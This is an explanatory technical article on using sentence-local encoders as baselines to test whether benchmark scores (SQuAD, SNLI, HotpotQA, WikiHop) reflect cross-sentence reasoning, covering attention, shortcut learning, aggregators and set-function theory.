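# Sentence-local versus whole-document encoders: testing whether benchmark scores show cross-sentence reasoning

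## Document encoders, benchmark scores and shortcuts

A document encoder is the part of a language-processing model that turns a text into numbers, which the rest of the model uses to compute an answer. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts and questions with known answers. Some benchmarks are meant to test whether a model can combine facts from different sentences. A high score is weak evidence of that ability, because a model may be able to answer many of the questions in an easier way. One check is to train a second model that encodes each sentence separately, so that no sentence affects how another is represented, and subtract its score from the first model's. A small gap suggests that few of the benchmark's questions require sentences to be encoded together, but it is much weaker evidence about how the first model reached its answers.

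### How an encoder connects one word with another

Before encoding, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers. The encoder then recomputes these vectors in a series of layers so that each vector reflects the surrounding text as well as the token itself. Most current encoders follow the transformer, the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. Their encoder had six layers and used 512 numbers per token.

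Each layer has two parts. A small feed-forward network processes every position in the text separately, with no access to its neighbors. Attention does the mixing, and it is the only operation in the encoder through which the content of one token can change the vector of another. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. To update a token, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token in the text, which yields one number per token. It divides these numbers by a constant and converts them into positive weights that add up to one. The token's new vector is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d_k for the length of a key, the whole operation is

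$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An engineer can also block the connection between two tokens by setting the number for that pair to minus infinity before the conversion, which gives the pair a weight of zero. Vaswani and colleagues used such a mask in the decoder, the half of their model that writes text, so that a word could not depend on the words after it. *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes the same mask for models that predict text from left to right, as most large language models do. In those models, the representation of a second sentence can depend on the first, but not the reverse. BERT, an encoder introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), has no such restriction, so every layer draws on context from both sides. A mask can also block connections between sentences, which gives a different kind of model.

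Suppose a model is given the text "The blue folder holds the contract. Ines took the blue folder to Porto" and asked where the contract is. A whole-document model encodes both sentences together, so each part of the text can influence how every other part is represented. Its vector for "folder" in the second sentence can therefore carry the information that this folder contains a contract. A sentence-local model encodes the sentences one at a time, perhaps with the question attached to each. Its vector for "folder" in the second sentence would be the same if the first sentence were about receipts. (If the model encodes each paragraph separately instead, it is paragraph-local.) An aggregator then turns the separate encodings into one answer. Some aggregators only pick the candidate with the highest score, while others are networks that can do some of the work of combining information from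 different sentences.

The sentence-local model will probably still answer this question correctly, because the question asks for a place and Porto is the only place in the text. A longer version is a better test because it adds a wrong answer that is as plausible as the right one unless the model uses both sentences: "The blue folder holds the contract and the red folder the receipts. Ines took the blue folder to Porto and the red folder to Braga." Swapping "contract" and "receipts" in the first sentence changes the right answer from Porto to Braga, even though the second sentence stays the same. A model that answers correctly both before and after the swap must have a cross-sentence interaction, an effect of one sentence on the output that depends on the content of another. A model that scores each place using only the sentence it appears in will be right about half the time.

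### What a score averages over

For questions with fixed options, the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. Free-text answers also need a rule for near misses. *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of more than 100,000 crowdsourced questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, uses two scores. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that the model produced. If a model answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", then, ignoring "the", precision is 1, recall is one half and F1 is about 0.67, while exact match is 0. Each question's F1 is the highest over all its reference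 answers, and the benchmark score is the average over questions.

A high average score can hide failure on every question that needs more than one sentence. *SQuAD* labeled 192 of its questions by hand and found that 13.6 percent were of this kind, often only because a pronoun had to be resolved. A model that failed all of these and answered every other question correctly would still score about 86 percent on such a sample, while human exact match on the test set was 77.0 percent. The same paper tested a regression model that used only features of the question, a candidate answer and the sentence containing that candidate. The model found the sentence with the answer for 79.3 percent of questions, but it often chose the wrong words within that sentence, and its F1 was 51.0.

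Models with equal average scores can also work in different ways. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT 100 times on the same data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the benchmark's own development set. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent. A user could not have told from the benchmark scores which models to trust with such pairs.

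Scores also depend on how correct answers are counted. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested recent reasoning models on 1,600 colored-grid puzzles, each with ten test inputs that follow the same rule. When a puzzle counted as solved only if all ten outputs were right, the best model solved fewer than 24 percent. A model that has found the rule should get every input right, so this stricter count better measures what the puzzles are meant to test. But it still counts only right answers, and the paper states that behavior alone does not show which abstractions a model has formed.

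### Shortcuts

This problem is called shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes move to other corners, it does no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by location.

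At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. If the test pictures come from the same distribution as the training pictures, all three rules earn the same score, and distinguishing them requires pictures that break the correlation between these features. The design of the network also matters, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filter everywhere in the image, could not have used location in this way. A sentence-local encoder's design instead rules out the intended solution to a cross-sentence question, so its right answers must come from some other rule or from the aggregator.

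The sentence-local model serves as a check that Geirhos and colleagues recommend, testing whether a baseline without access to the intended features does better than expected. One of their examples is a system that answers questions about a film without having received the film. They caution that a strong baseline does not imply that neural networks lack the ability that a dataset is meant to test. It is a reason not to confuse performance on the dataset with that ability, and the same caution applies here.

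### Half the input, twice the majority score

The best-known early case of shortcuts in language benchmarks comes from natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). For the large SNLI dataset, crowd workers saw an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. In 2018 two groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Such a model is called a partial-input baseline because it receives only part of the input, and its score measures how well that part alone predicts the label. Since the correct label depends on the premise, a classifier that never sees the premise should do no better than one that always names the most common label.

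Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a recurrent network and covered ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the datasets. On SPR, it beat the best published result for a model given the full input.

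| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | Poliak and colleagues |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | 35.4% | 53.9% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| SPR | 65.4% | 86.6% | Poliak and colleagues |
| SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% | Poliak and colleagues |

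The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a contradiction quickly, people negated something, so "nobody" and "no" predict that label. So does "cat", probably because many of the captions were about dogs. Neutral hypotheses were longer and often added a purpose or a cause. Entailed ones replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the example in the workers' instructions. No single word was frequent enough to account for the result, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that workers used many heuristics.

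They then tested whether full models exploit these cues by splitting the test sets into Easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4 percent on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the Hard part, and the researchers inferred that such models rely heavily on the artifacts. This inference is less secure than the hypothesis-only result. The hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the Hard items by construction, so a model that scores 72.7 percent on them is also using other information. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) points out that a model may still rely on an informative premise for Easy items, even though the hypothesis would have been enough. That study instead paired hypotheses with uninformative premises. The accuracy of RoBERTa, a BERT-type encoder, was below chance on Hard hypotheses and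 23.3 points lower than on Easy ones. This is direct evidence of a bias in the trained model, though the model may behave differently when the premise is informative.

### What has changed with large language models

Models newer than those of 2018 still use shortcuts. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats it as well documented that models reach high benchmark accuracy through spurious correlations, and a survey, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), covers shortcuts that models pick up from the examples in a prompt. Data written by language models instead of crowd workers also contains artifacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on SNLI reached 72 percent on SNLI and 88 percent on inference data written by GPT-4.

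The larger change is that a good partial-input score may now reflect reasoning as well as surface cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 large language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on a set of grade-school science questions. The classifiers of 2018 could hardly have done more than detect surface cues, but these models wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers sorted 180 of the traces by strategy. In some, the model used a shallow strategy, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, it recalled facts, eliminated false statements, or guessed the missing question and then answered it. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83 percent of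 the cases where it answered correctly and 9 percent of the cases where it answered incorrectly. A written trace may not reflect the computation behind an answer, but these traces passed three standard checks, and the researchers treat them as soft evidence.

If a model can reconstruct the missing part of the input, its score overstates how many items contain a shortcut. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tried to correct for this in an audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They counted an item as flawed only if models solved it from the options alone and also failed to infer the real question. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, adding the second condition cut the share of flawed items from 83 percent to 6 percent. Part of that drop may come from memorization, because the audit found 47 percent of TruthfulQA's items online, and a model that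 saw an item in training could recall the question rather than infer it. Still, solving an item from part of the input is no longer enough to show that the item contains a shortcut. That conclusion needed little further argument when the baseline only counted words.

### Two claims that need different evidence

Two claims about cross-sentence reasoning are easy to confuse: that a benchmark can be solved without combining sentences, and that a particular model does not combine sentences. The question throughout is which claim a given experiment supports, and how strongly.

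The claim about the benchmark is that its questions can be answered without joining information across sentences. A single sentence-local model with a high score establishes this for the questions it answers correctly, provided that its aggregator did not do the joining, and regardless of how other models work. The claim about a model concerns one set of trained weights, so another model's score cannot settle it. For example, a whole-document model may connect the contract to the folder and the folder to Porto even in a text where looking for a place name would have been enough.

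Evidence about the trained model has to come from testing that model, for instance by editing one sentence so that the right answer changes and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this with premises, and their model's answers changed correctly in most cases. They regard a strong partial-input baseline as a reason to suspect that a model ignores context, but not as proof. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and found that whether models use the context depends on the task and the data.

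However, a model can use both sentences without reasoning about how they relate. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built test pairs on which simple heuristics fail. One such heuristic is that a hypothesis follows if all its words occur in the premise. BERT did very poorly on these pairs after training on MultiNLI, which suggests that it had adopted such heuristics. A model has to use both sentences to check for word overlap, so it would pass a test for cross-sentence interaction even if it wrongly inferred "The lawyer visited the doctor" from "The doctor visited the lawyer".

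## How a sentence-local model is built, and where sentences can still interact

Building a sentence-local model takes five steps: splitting the text, encoding each sentence, aggregating the encodings into one answer, training, and scoring. Only the encoding step keeps the sentences apart. The aggregator's design determines how much the model can still combine information across sentences after encoding, and what a comparison with a whole-document model means.

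### From a text to a score

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a sentence-local model to estimate how many questions in two benchmarks can be answered without connecting sentences. They made the task easier than usual: the model does not have to produce the answer, only to pick a sentence that contains it. A recurrent network, which processes words one after another, turns the question into a vector h_q and the i-th sentence into a vector h_i. The score of that sentence is

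$$S_i=h_i^{\top}Wh_q$$

where W is a matrix of weights learned in training. No other sentence affects S_i. The model then turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, the same conversion as in attention:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

The denominator includes every sentence, so the probability of one sentence depends on the scores of the others. Dividing by it does not change the ranking, and at test time the model picks the sentence with the highest score.

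Training maximizes the logarithm of the total probability of all sentences that contain the correct answer, so nobody has to mark which sentence is the real evidence. Scoring likewise counts a pick as correct if the sentence contains the answer, and the better of Chen and Durrett's two models succeeded on more than half the questions in both benchmarks. This rule is lenient. In the example from the previous section, "Ines took the blue folder to Porto and the red folder to Braga", a model would get full credit for picking this sentence even if it could not tell which city was right. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that their method may therefore overestimate performance, though they say such cases are a minority in HotpotQA, one of the two benchmarks. Their accuracy figures also cannot be subtracted from the F1 of a whole-document model that has to produce the answer itself, because a gap is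 only meaningful if both models do the same task under the same scoring rule.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) uses a model that produces answers and takes the paragraph as its unit. The model joins the question and one paragraph into a single sequence, passes it through BERT, and computes four numbers from the output. Three rate the possible kinds of answer (a span of text, "yes" or "no"), and the fourth, y_empty, is low when the paragraph seems to contain the answer. The model does this for each of the ten paragraphs that come with a HotpotQA question, then takes its answer from the paragraph with the lowest y_empty. In training, the target for y_empty is 0 for the paragraph with the answer and 1 for the rest.

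These designs also differ in where they combine the question with the text. Chen and Durrett's simpler model combines the question and sentence only in the final product. In their other version, the words of the question and the sentence attend to each other, and it did better on every benchmark they tried. In the BERT model of Min and colleagues, the question and paragraph interact from the first layer. All three process segments separately, so this choice is unrelated to cross-sentence reasoning, but it does affect the gap between sentence-local and whole-document scores. A sentence-local model that matches questions to sentences poorly will score low, making the whole-document model seem to gain more from context than it does.

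### Three aggregators

Write h_i for the encoding of the i-th sentence, with the question included if there is one. The simplest aggregator selects one sentence and ignores the rest:

$$\hat{y}=r(h_k),\qquad k=\arg\max_i s(h_i)$$

Here s scores each sentence, and r extracts an answer from the highest-scoring one. Both models above work this way, with a low y_empty serving as a high score.

Another option is to add up evidence. Each sentence gives a number of points to each candidate answer y, and the candidate with the largest total wins:

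$$S(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(h_i,y)$$

For a yes-or-no question, the model computes only one total and answers "yes" if it exceeds a threshold. The model is additive, so several sentences can contribute to its answer, but the points a sentence adds never depend on the content of any other sentence.

The third aggregator passes all the encodings to a further neural network g:

$$\hat{y}=g(h_1,h_2,\ldots,h_n)$$

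The network that combines the sentence vectors may be a few feed-forward layers, a recurrent network that runs from sentence to sentence, or an attention layer in which each sentence's vector draws on all the others. Any of these aggregators can let the model use information across sentences, even though it encodes each sentence separately.

A model described as treating sentences independently may still let them interact. In *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018) propose two models that summarize a document by choosing sentences from it and, in their words, "extract sentences independently". The decisions are independent in that choosing one sentence does not change the probability of choosing another. But each sentence's probability depends on the encodings of all the sentences, because a recurrent network or an attention layer connects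 them first. In symbols, the models compute p(y_i | h_1, …, h_n), while a fully sentence-local model would compute p(y_i | h_i).

### Two fair bits

The effect of the aggregator is easiest to see in a text of two sentences. One states whether the front door is locked, and the other states whether the back door is locked. The bit a is 1 if the front door is locked and 0 if not, and the bit b is defined the same way for the back door. The bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the four combinations are equally common.

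| a | b | a + b | "Are both locked?" | "Is exactly one locked?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | no |

An additive model can get "a and b" right in all four cases by answering "yes" when a + b is above 1.5. No additive model can do the same for "exactly one of a and b". Suppose sentence one contributes f(a), sentence two contributes g(b), and the model answers "yes" when the total exceeds t. The two "yes" cases require f(0) + g(1) > t and f(1) + g(0) > t, so the sum of all four values must exceed 2t. The two "no" cases require f(0) + g(0) ≤ t and f(1) + g(1) ≤ t, so the same sum must be at most 2t. These requirements contradict each other, so the model gets at least one of the four cases wrong. It can reach 75 percent by answering "yes" whenever at least one of a and b is true. For the same reason, a perceptron,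 a single artificial neuron that thresholds a weighted sum, can compute "and" and "or" but not "exactly one", as Yang (2025) explains in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*.

A model that selects one sentence has the same limits. It can always answer "a and b" correctly by scoring a sentence about an open door higher than one about a locked door, then answering "no" if the selected sentence is about an open door and "yes" otherwise. For "exactly one", the same bit in one sentence requires opposite answers depending on the other sentence. To get all four cases right, each of the four possible sentences would have to score higher than the next in a circle, which is impossible.

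Now keep the encodings as they are and put a small network after the sum. With s = a + b, let it compute

$$\rho(s)=\max(0,s)-2\max(0,s-1)$$

This gives 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2, which is the correct answer to "exactly one" every time.

| Aggregator | "a and b" | "Exactly one" |
|---|---|---|
| None (one fixed sentence only) | 75% | 50% |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 100% | 75% |
| Sum and threshold | 100% | 75% |
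| Sum and small network | 100% | 100% |

A whole-document model would get 100 percent on both questions. For "exactly one", its lead over the sentence-local model is 25 points when the sentence-local model uses one aggregator and zero when it uses another, although the encoder and the task are the same. Someone who saw only the zero gap might conclude that the question does not require combining sentences, when the small network had combined them.

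Real benchmarks contain both kinds of question. Min and colleagues' examples from HotpotQA include "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?", which has the form "a and b", and a question about whether two companies are in the same state. "Same" is the opposite of "exactly one" when there are only two possible values. The folder text also has this "same" form if both sentences can vary, because the contract is in Porto if it is in the blue folder and the blue folder went to Porto, or if neither is true.

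An additive model can answer questions that need two sentences, as long as each sentence always pushes the answer in the same direction, so a perfect additive score does not mean that one sentence was enough. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) notes that for "a and b", a 0 in either input settles the answer. A 1 does not, so a "yes" always requires both sentences. In *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, Griffith and Koch (2012) measure how much information about an answer exists only in the combination of inputs. For "exactly one", each bit alone carries no information and the pair carries one full bit. For "a and b", they put the combined part between 0.189 and 0.5 bits, out of about 0.81 in total.

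This also complicates the search for interactions in a model's output. Suppose an additive model computes 4a + 4b − 6 and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. If b is 0, changing a from 0 to 1 raises the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 12 percent. If b is 1, the same change raises it from 12 to 88 percent. The effect of one sentence seems to depend on the other, but changing a adds 4 to the total in both cases. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, writing about psychology experiments, call an interaction removable if a monotonic change of the measurement scale can undo it. The interaction in "exactly one" is not removable, because locking the front door changes the answer from "no" to "yes" in one case and from "yes" to "no" in the other.

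With richer inputs, an additive model can do much worse than 75 percent. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) study models that combine text and images, and also define an additive model as the sum of a text score and an image score. To check their method for removing interactions from a trained model, they made an artificial task with two random vectors of 100 numbers each. The label depends on whether the dot product of the vectors is positive, which cannot be determined from either vector alone. A linear model, which is additive, got 52.8 percent, where guessing gets 50, and a feed-forward network got 99.0 percent.

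### Why separate encoding need not limit a model

The small network in the door example is a special case of a general result. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that if the possible elements are countable, any function of a set that ignores the order of its elements can be written as

$$f(X)=\rho\left(\sum_{x\in X}\phi(x)\right)$$

Here φ encodes each element separately, and ρ acts only on the sum. The encoding can also depend on additional information, such as a question.

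The proof numbers all possible elements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and encodes element number c as 4^(−c), which in base 4 has a single 1 in position c after the point. The digits of the sum then show exactly which elements are present, so ρ can recover the whole set before computing anything. This works for sentences because they are finite strings of characters and therefore countable. Pairing each sentence with its position preserves the document's order and keeps repeated sentences distinct. So in principle a model that encodes each sentence separately can compute anything that a whole-document model can.

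No practical network could use this encoding, because neural networks compute continuous functions. *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2019) showed that for some functions, any encoding into a single number has to jump at every point, giving very different codes to arbitrarily close inputs. If φ and ρ must be continuous and the elements are real numbers, the sum needs at least M dimensions for a model to represent every continuous order-independent function of M elements, and M dimensions are enough.

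Their proof shows that the limit applies even to finding the largest number in a set. If the model can always find the maximum from the sum of encodings, two sets of the same size with equal sums must have the same maximum. Removing that number from both sets leaves their sums equal, so the remaining sets also have the same maximum. Repeating this shows that the two sets are identical. The sum must therefore distinguish all sets of M numbers, and no continuous function can do that with fewer than M dimensions.

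Some functions, such as the mean, do not need that many dimensions. Wagstaff and colleagues also trained networks to predict the median of a set and found that the error stopped falling before the number of dimensions reached M. The number at which it stopped grew roughly in line with the size of the set. They explain that the networks had learned only to estimate the median for the kind of data they were trained on, not to compute it exactly. Likewise, a sentence-local model that does well on a benchmark may only be estimating the answers for that kind of data.

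The theorem does not give a minimum size for sentence encodings, since a sentence contains much more than one real number. *Advances in Set Function Learning*, a 2025 survey, gives a version for vectors, in which a model of the Deep Sets form can approximate any continuous order-independent function on sets of a fixed size as closely as desired. Still, the folder text shows why size matters. When the model encodes "Ines took the blue folder to Porto and the red folder to Braga" on its own, it has no information about which folder holds the contract, so the encoding must keep both destinations. With twenty folders it would have to keep twenty destinations, while a whole-document encoder can discard all but the relevant one.

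A model may also be able to represent a function without learning it. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested where a model should combine two texts. Their task is to decide which of 19 human values, such as tradition or personal security, a sentence in a political text expresses. They gave DeBERTa, a BERT-type encoder, the document and short notes about the values. One version encoded the document and notes together. Another encoded them separately and joined the two resulting vectors just before the classifier. A third added an attention layer between the separate encodings. Encoding them together worked best at both model sizes tested. Yeste and Rosso caution that the other versions may need more tuning, and that they added attention only at the last layer. If the same holds for sentences within a document, a score gap between sentence-local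 and whole-document encoders may partly reflect how hard it is to learn to combine facts after encoding.

### Leaks between sentences

Even with a simple aggregator, information can pass between sentences before or during encoding. A paragraph in HotpotQA begins by naming the Lomako Forest Reserve and continues, "It was established in 1991 especially to protect the habitat of the Bonobo apes." Encoded alone, the second sentence does not identify the reserve, but it does if the researchers add the page title to each sentence or run software that replaces pronouns with the names they refer to. The sentences are then connected before encoding starts. A paragraph-local model can make the same connection without preprocessing because it encodes both sentences together. Such a model can therefore help test whether a benchmark requires connecting paragraphs, but not whether it requires connecting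 sentences.

Overlapping segments cause a similar problem. If each segment includes the preceding sentence, the encoder can connect neighbors, and a network that takes all the segments as input can link these connections into longer chains. Position features are a milder case. A sentence's position in a document contains no information about what the other sentences say, but it can be a strong cue. Kedzie and colleagues found that position dominated what models learned in news summarization. A high score for a sentence-local model with position features may therefore depend little on the content of the sentences.

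The selection of evidence is easier to overlook. Suppose the text has separate sentences about the two folders, "Ines took the blue folder to Porto" and "Ines took the red folder to Braga". A retrieval system that has processed the whole text may infer that the contract is in the blue folder and pass on only the sentence about Porto. The sentence-local model then gets the answer right because it has only one city to choose from, but the reasoning happened in the retrieval system. Yeste and Rosso avoided this with their encoders by limiting the search query to the text the model was allowed to use, so when the model got only one sentence, the search for relevant notes used only that sentence.

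Leaks can also occur inside the encoder if researchers process the whole text in one pass and use a mask to separate the sentences (block attention). If attention runs both ways between the question and each sentence, information from one sentence can enter the question's vectors in one layer and reach another sentence in the next. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, a 2026 study of search models, blocked attention within documents but could not rule out that document information still reached the model through the query.

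A simple check is to change one sentence, rerun the entire pipeline, including any preprocessing, and see whether the encoding of any other sentence changes. If one does, the model is not sentence-local.

### Matching the two models

A gap in scores measures the value of encoding sentences together only if the two models are alike in every other way. They should have the same size, pretraining and training data, and researchers should put equal effort into tuning them. Hessel and Lee warn that differences between models are often small and may come from the way researchers searched for settings, from random seeds or from the number of models compared. Repeating the training helps separate a real difference from chance. Kedzie and colleagues trained each model from five random starting points, and they varied the sentence encoder and the aggregator separately to distinguish their effects.

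*Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (2026) illustrates why a test of context needs matched models. The study used BERT to detect how sentences in German climate news frame climate change. F1 was in the low 0.70s with the target sentence alone and 0.83 with the preceding sentence added. A large language model given the entire article reached 0.78. Only the comparison between the two versions of BERT isolates the effect of context. The large language model's score differs from both BERT scores, but the model changes along with the context, so these differences don't show whether the additional text helps or hurts.

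It also helps to widen the input in steps. Yeste and Rosso gave each model the target sentence alone, then up to two sentences on either side, then as much of the document as fit into 824 tokens for the encoders, or the full text for the language models. They kept the same target sentences and the same split between training and test data. They trained each encoder three times in each condition, with the same three random seeds and one fixed threshold for predictions. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the 19 values so that rare values count as much as common ones.

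| Model | Sentence only | Two sentences on either side | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 0.260 | 0.280 | 0.285 |
| DeBERTa large | 0.242 | 0.207 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.198 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.215 | 0.193 | 0.171 |
| Mistral 123B | 0.208 | 0.216 | 0.202 |

Most of the smaller DeBERTa's gain comes from the nearest sentences. For the larger DeBERTa, nearby sentences lower the score but the full document raises it, so a study that tested only one wider setting could have concluded either that added context helps or that it hurts. The larger DeBERTa also does worse on single sentences, despite having more than twice as many parameters. Using it as the sentence-local model and the smaller DeBERTa as the whole-document model would give a gap of 0.043 instead of 0.025.

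The last three models in the table are large language models that were given instructions but no training on the task. All three did worse with the full document than with the sentence alone. Both DeBERTa models learned to benefit from the document, so these results don't show that it lacks useful information. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026) reports a similar test of a language model without task training, in which the result depends on how the score is averaged. F1 was 0.294 for the sentence alone and 0.283 for the full article when pooled over all decisions, but 0.251 and 0.252 when averaged over categories.

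Even with matched models, a longer input can raise the score for reasons other than what it says about the target. Yeste and Rosso tested this with their notes about values. Adding the two most relevant notes to the document raised the smaller DeBERTa's score from 0.285 to 0.314, but adding two random notes raised it to 0.311. They conclude that the encoder benefited mainly from seeing descriptions of the values at all. They did not run the equivalent test on the document itself, and they leave open whether the document helps the encoders because of its information or only because of its length.

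## Sentence-local and paragraph-local models on multi-hop questions

In 2019, two research groups tested sentence-local and paragraph-local models on HotpotQA and WikiHop, benchmarks whose creators wanted questions that no single document could answer. Both groups concluded that one sentence or one paragraph was enough to answer a large share of the questions. The size of that share depends on the counting method. On one kind of question, the paragraph-local model did hardly better than guessing.

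### Questions meant to need two documents

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected 112,779 questions from crowd workers for *HotpotQA*. Each worker saw paragraphs from two Wikipedia articles, wrote a question that required reasoning about both, and marked the sentences that determine the answer, called supporting facts. Most are bridge questions, which lead from one article to the other. For example, to find out when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, a reader has to identify him as Thom Yorke and then look up his birthday. The others are comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

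In the standard version, a model receives the two paragraphs the worker saw, known as gold paragraphs, shuffled with eight distractors. A search program picks the distractors from Wikipedia because they share words with the question. In the open-domain version, the model has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles instead.

Yang and colleagues tried to keep easy questions out of the development and test sets. They checked samples from the most productive workers and moved 18,089 questions into the training set, all from workers whose questions mostly needed one paragraph. They also moved 56,814 questions that their models answered correctly with high confidence. This second filter made the test sets harder but not more multi-hop. By their count, 93.3 percent of the questions it removed were multi-hop, compared with 92.0 percent of those in the development set. In a sample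 of 100 development and test questions, they judged that only 6 percent could be answered from one of the two paragraphs.

WikiHop has more than 40,000 questions generated from a database of facts. Each question consists of a relation and an entity, such as "place_of_birth gregorio di cecco". The model gets several Wikipedia documents and chooses from about ten candidate answers.

### Finding the sentence that contains the answer

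Chen and Durrett tested on both benchmarks whether a model could pick a sentence containing the answer. The previous section gave the formula for the simpler of their two models. The stronger one, Factored BiDAF, adds attention between the words of the question and the sentence. It then combines the sentence's word vectors into one by keeping the largest value in each dimension, and a feed-forward network turns the result into the sentence's score.

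Training rewards only the total probability a model assigns to the sentences that contain the answer, so the model can put all its probability on whichever one is easiest to recognize, even if that sentence doesn't justify the answer.

| Method | SQuAD | HotpotQA | WikiHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored BiDAF | 88.0% | 57.2% | 66.1% |
| Simpler model | 70.0% | 45.4% | 60.9% |
| Sentence picked at random | 22.1% | 5.4% | 6.5% |

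SQuAD is the reference because few of its questions need more than one sentence. Factored BiDAF scores 31 points lower on HotpotQA than on SQuAD, but not all of that drop is due to questions that need several sentences. HotpotQA's texts are also longer, and a randomly chosen sentence is only a quarter as likely to contain the answer. The encoder also affects the score. Factored BiDAF beats the simple model by 12 points on HotpotQA with the same information, so a better sentence-local model might score higher still.

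Chen and Durrett illustrate the result with a question that asks for the city where the Oberoi family's "hotel company" has its "head office". One sentence in the text links the family to the Oberoi Group. Another reads, "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi." Answering the question is meant to take two steps, from the family to the group and from the group to Delhi. A sentence-local model can skip the first step, because the second sentence shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question and contains a city.

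The shortcut works because the company's name includes "Oberoi" and the text describes no other hotel company with a head office. If the name did not include "Oberoi" and the text described a second hotel company with its head office in Mumbai, the two head-office sentences would match the question equally well, and a model would need the sentence about the family to choose between them.

### Answering without the documents

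Chen and Durrett also tested a baseline that uses no documents. It encodes the question and each candidate answer, multiplies the two vectors, and picks the candidate with the highest score. It got 59.7 percent on WikiHop. Three published systems that use the documents got 56.0 percent (Coref-GRU), 62.8 percent (MHQA-GRN) and 64.8 percent (Entity-GCN), so the best of them beat the baseline by only about five points. One likely reason the baseline does so well is that the candidates differ in type. For a question about the employer of someone named Navarro, only one candidate, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, is an organization that could employ a person.

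The same cue may account for part of the 66.1 percent in the sentence test. If a question asks for an employer, a sentence that mentions a university is a good choice even if it is about somebody else.

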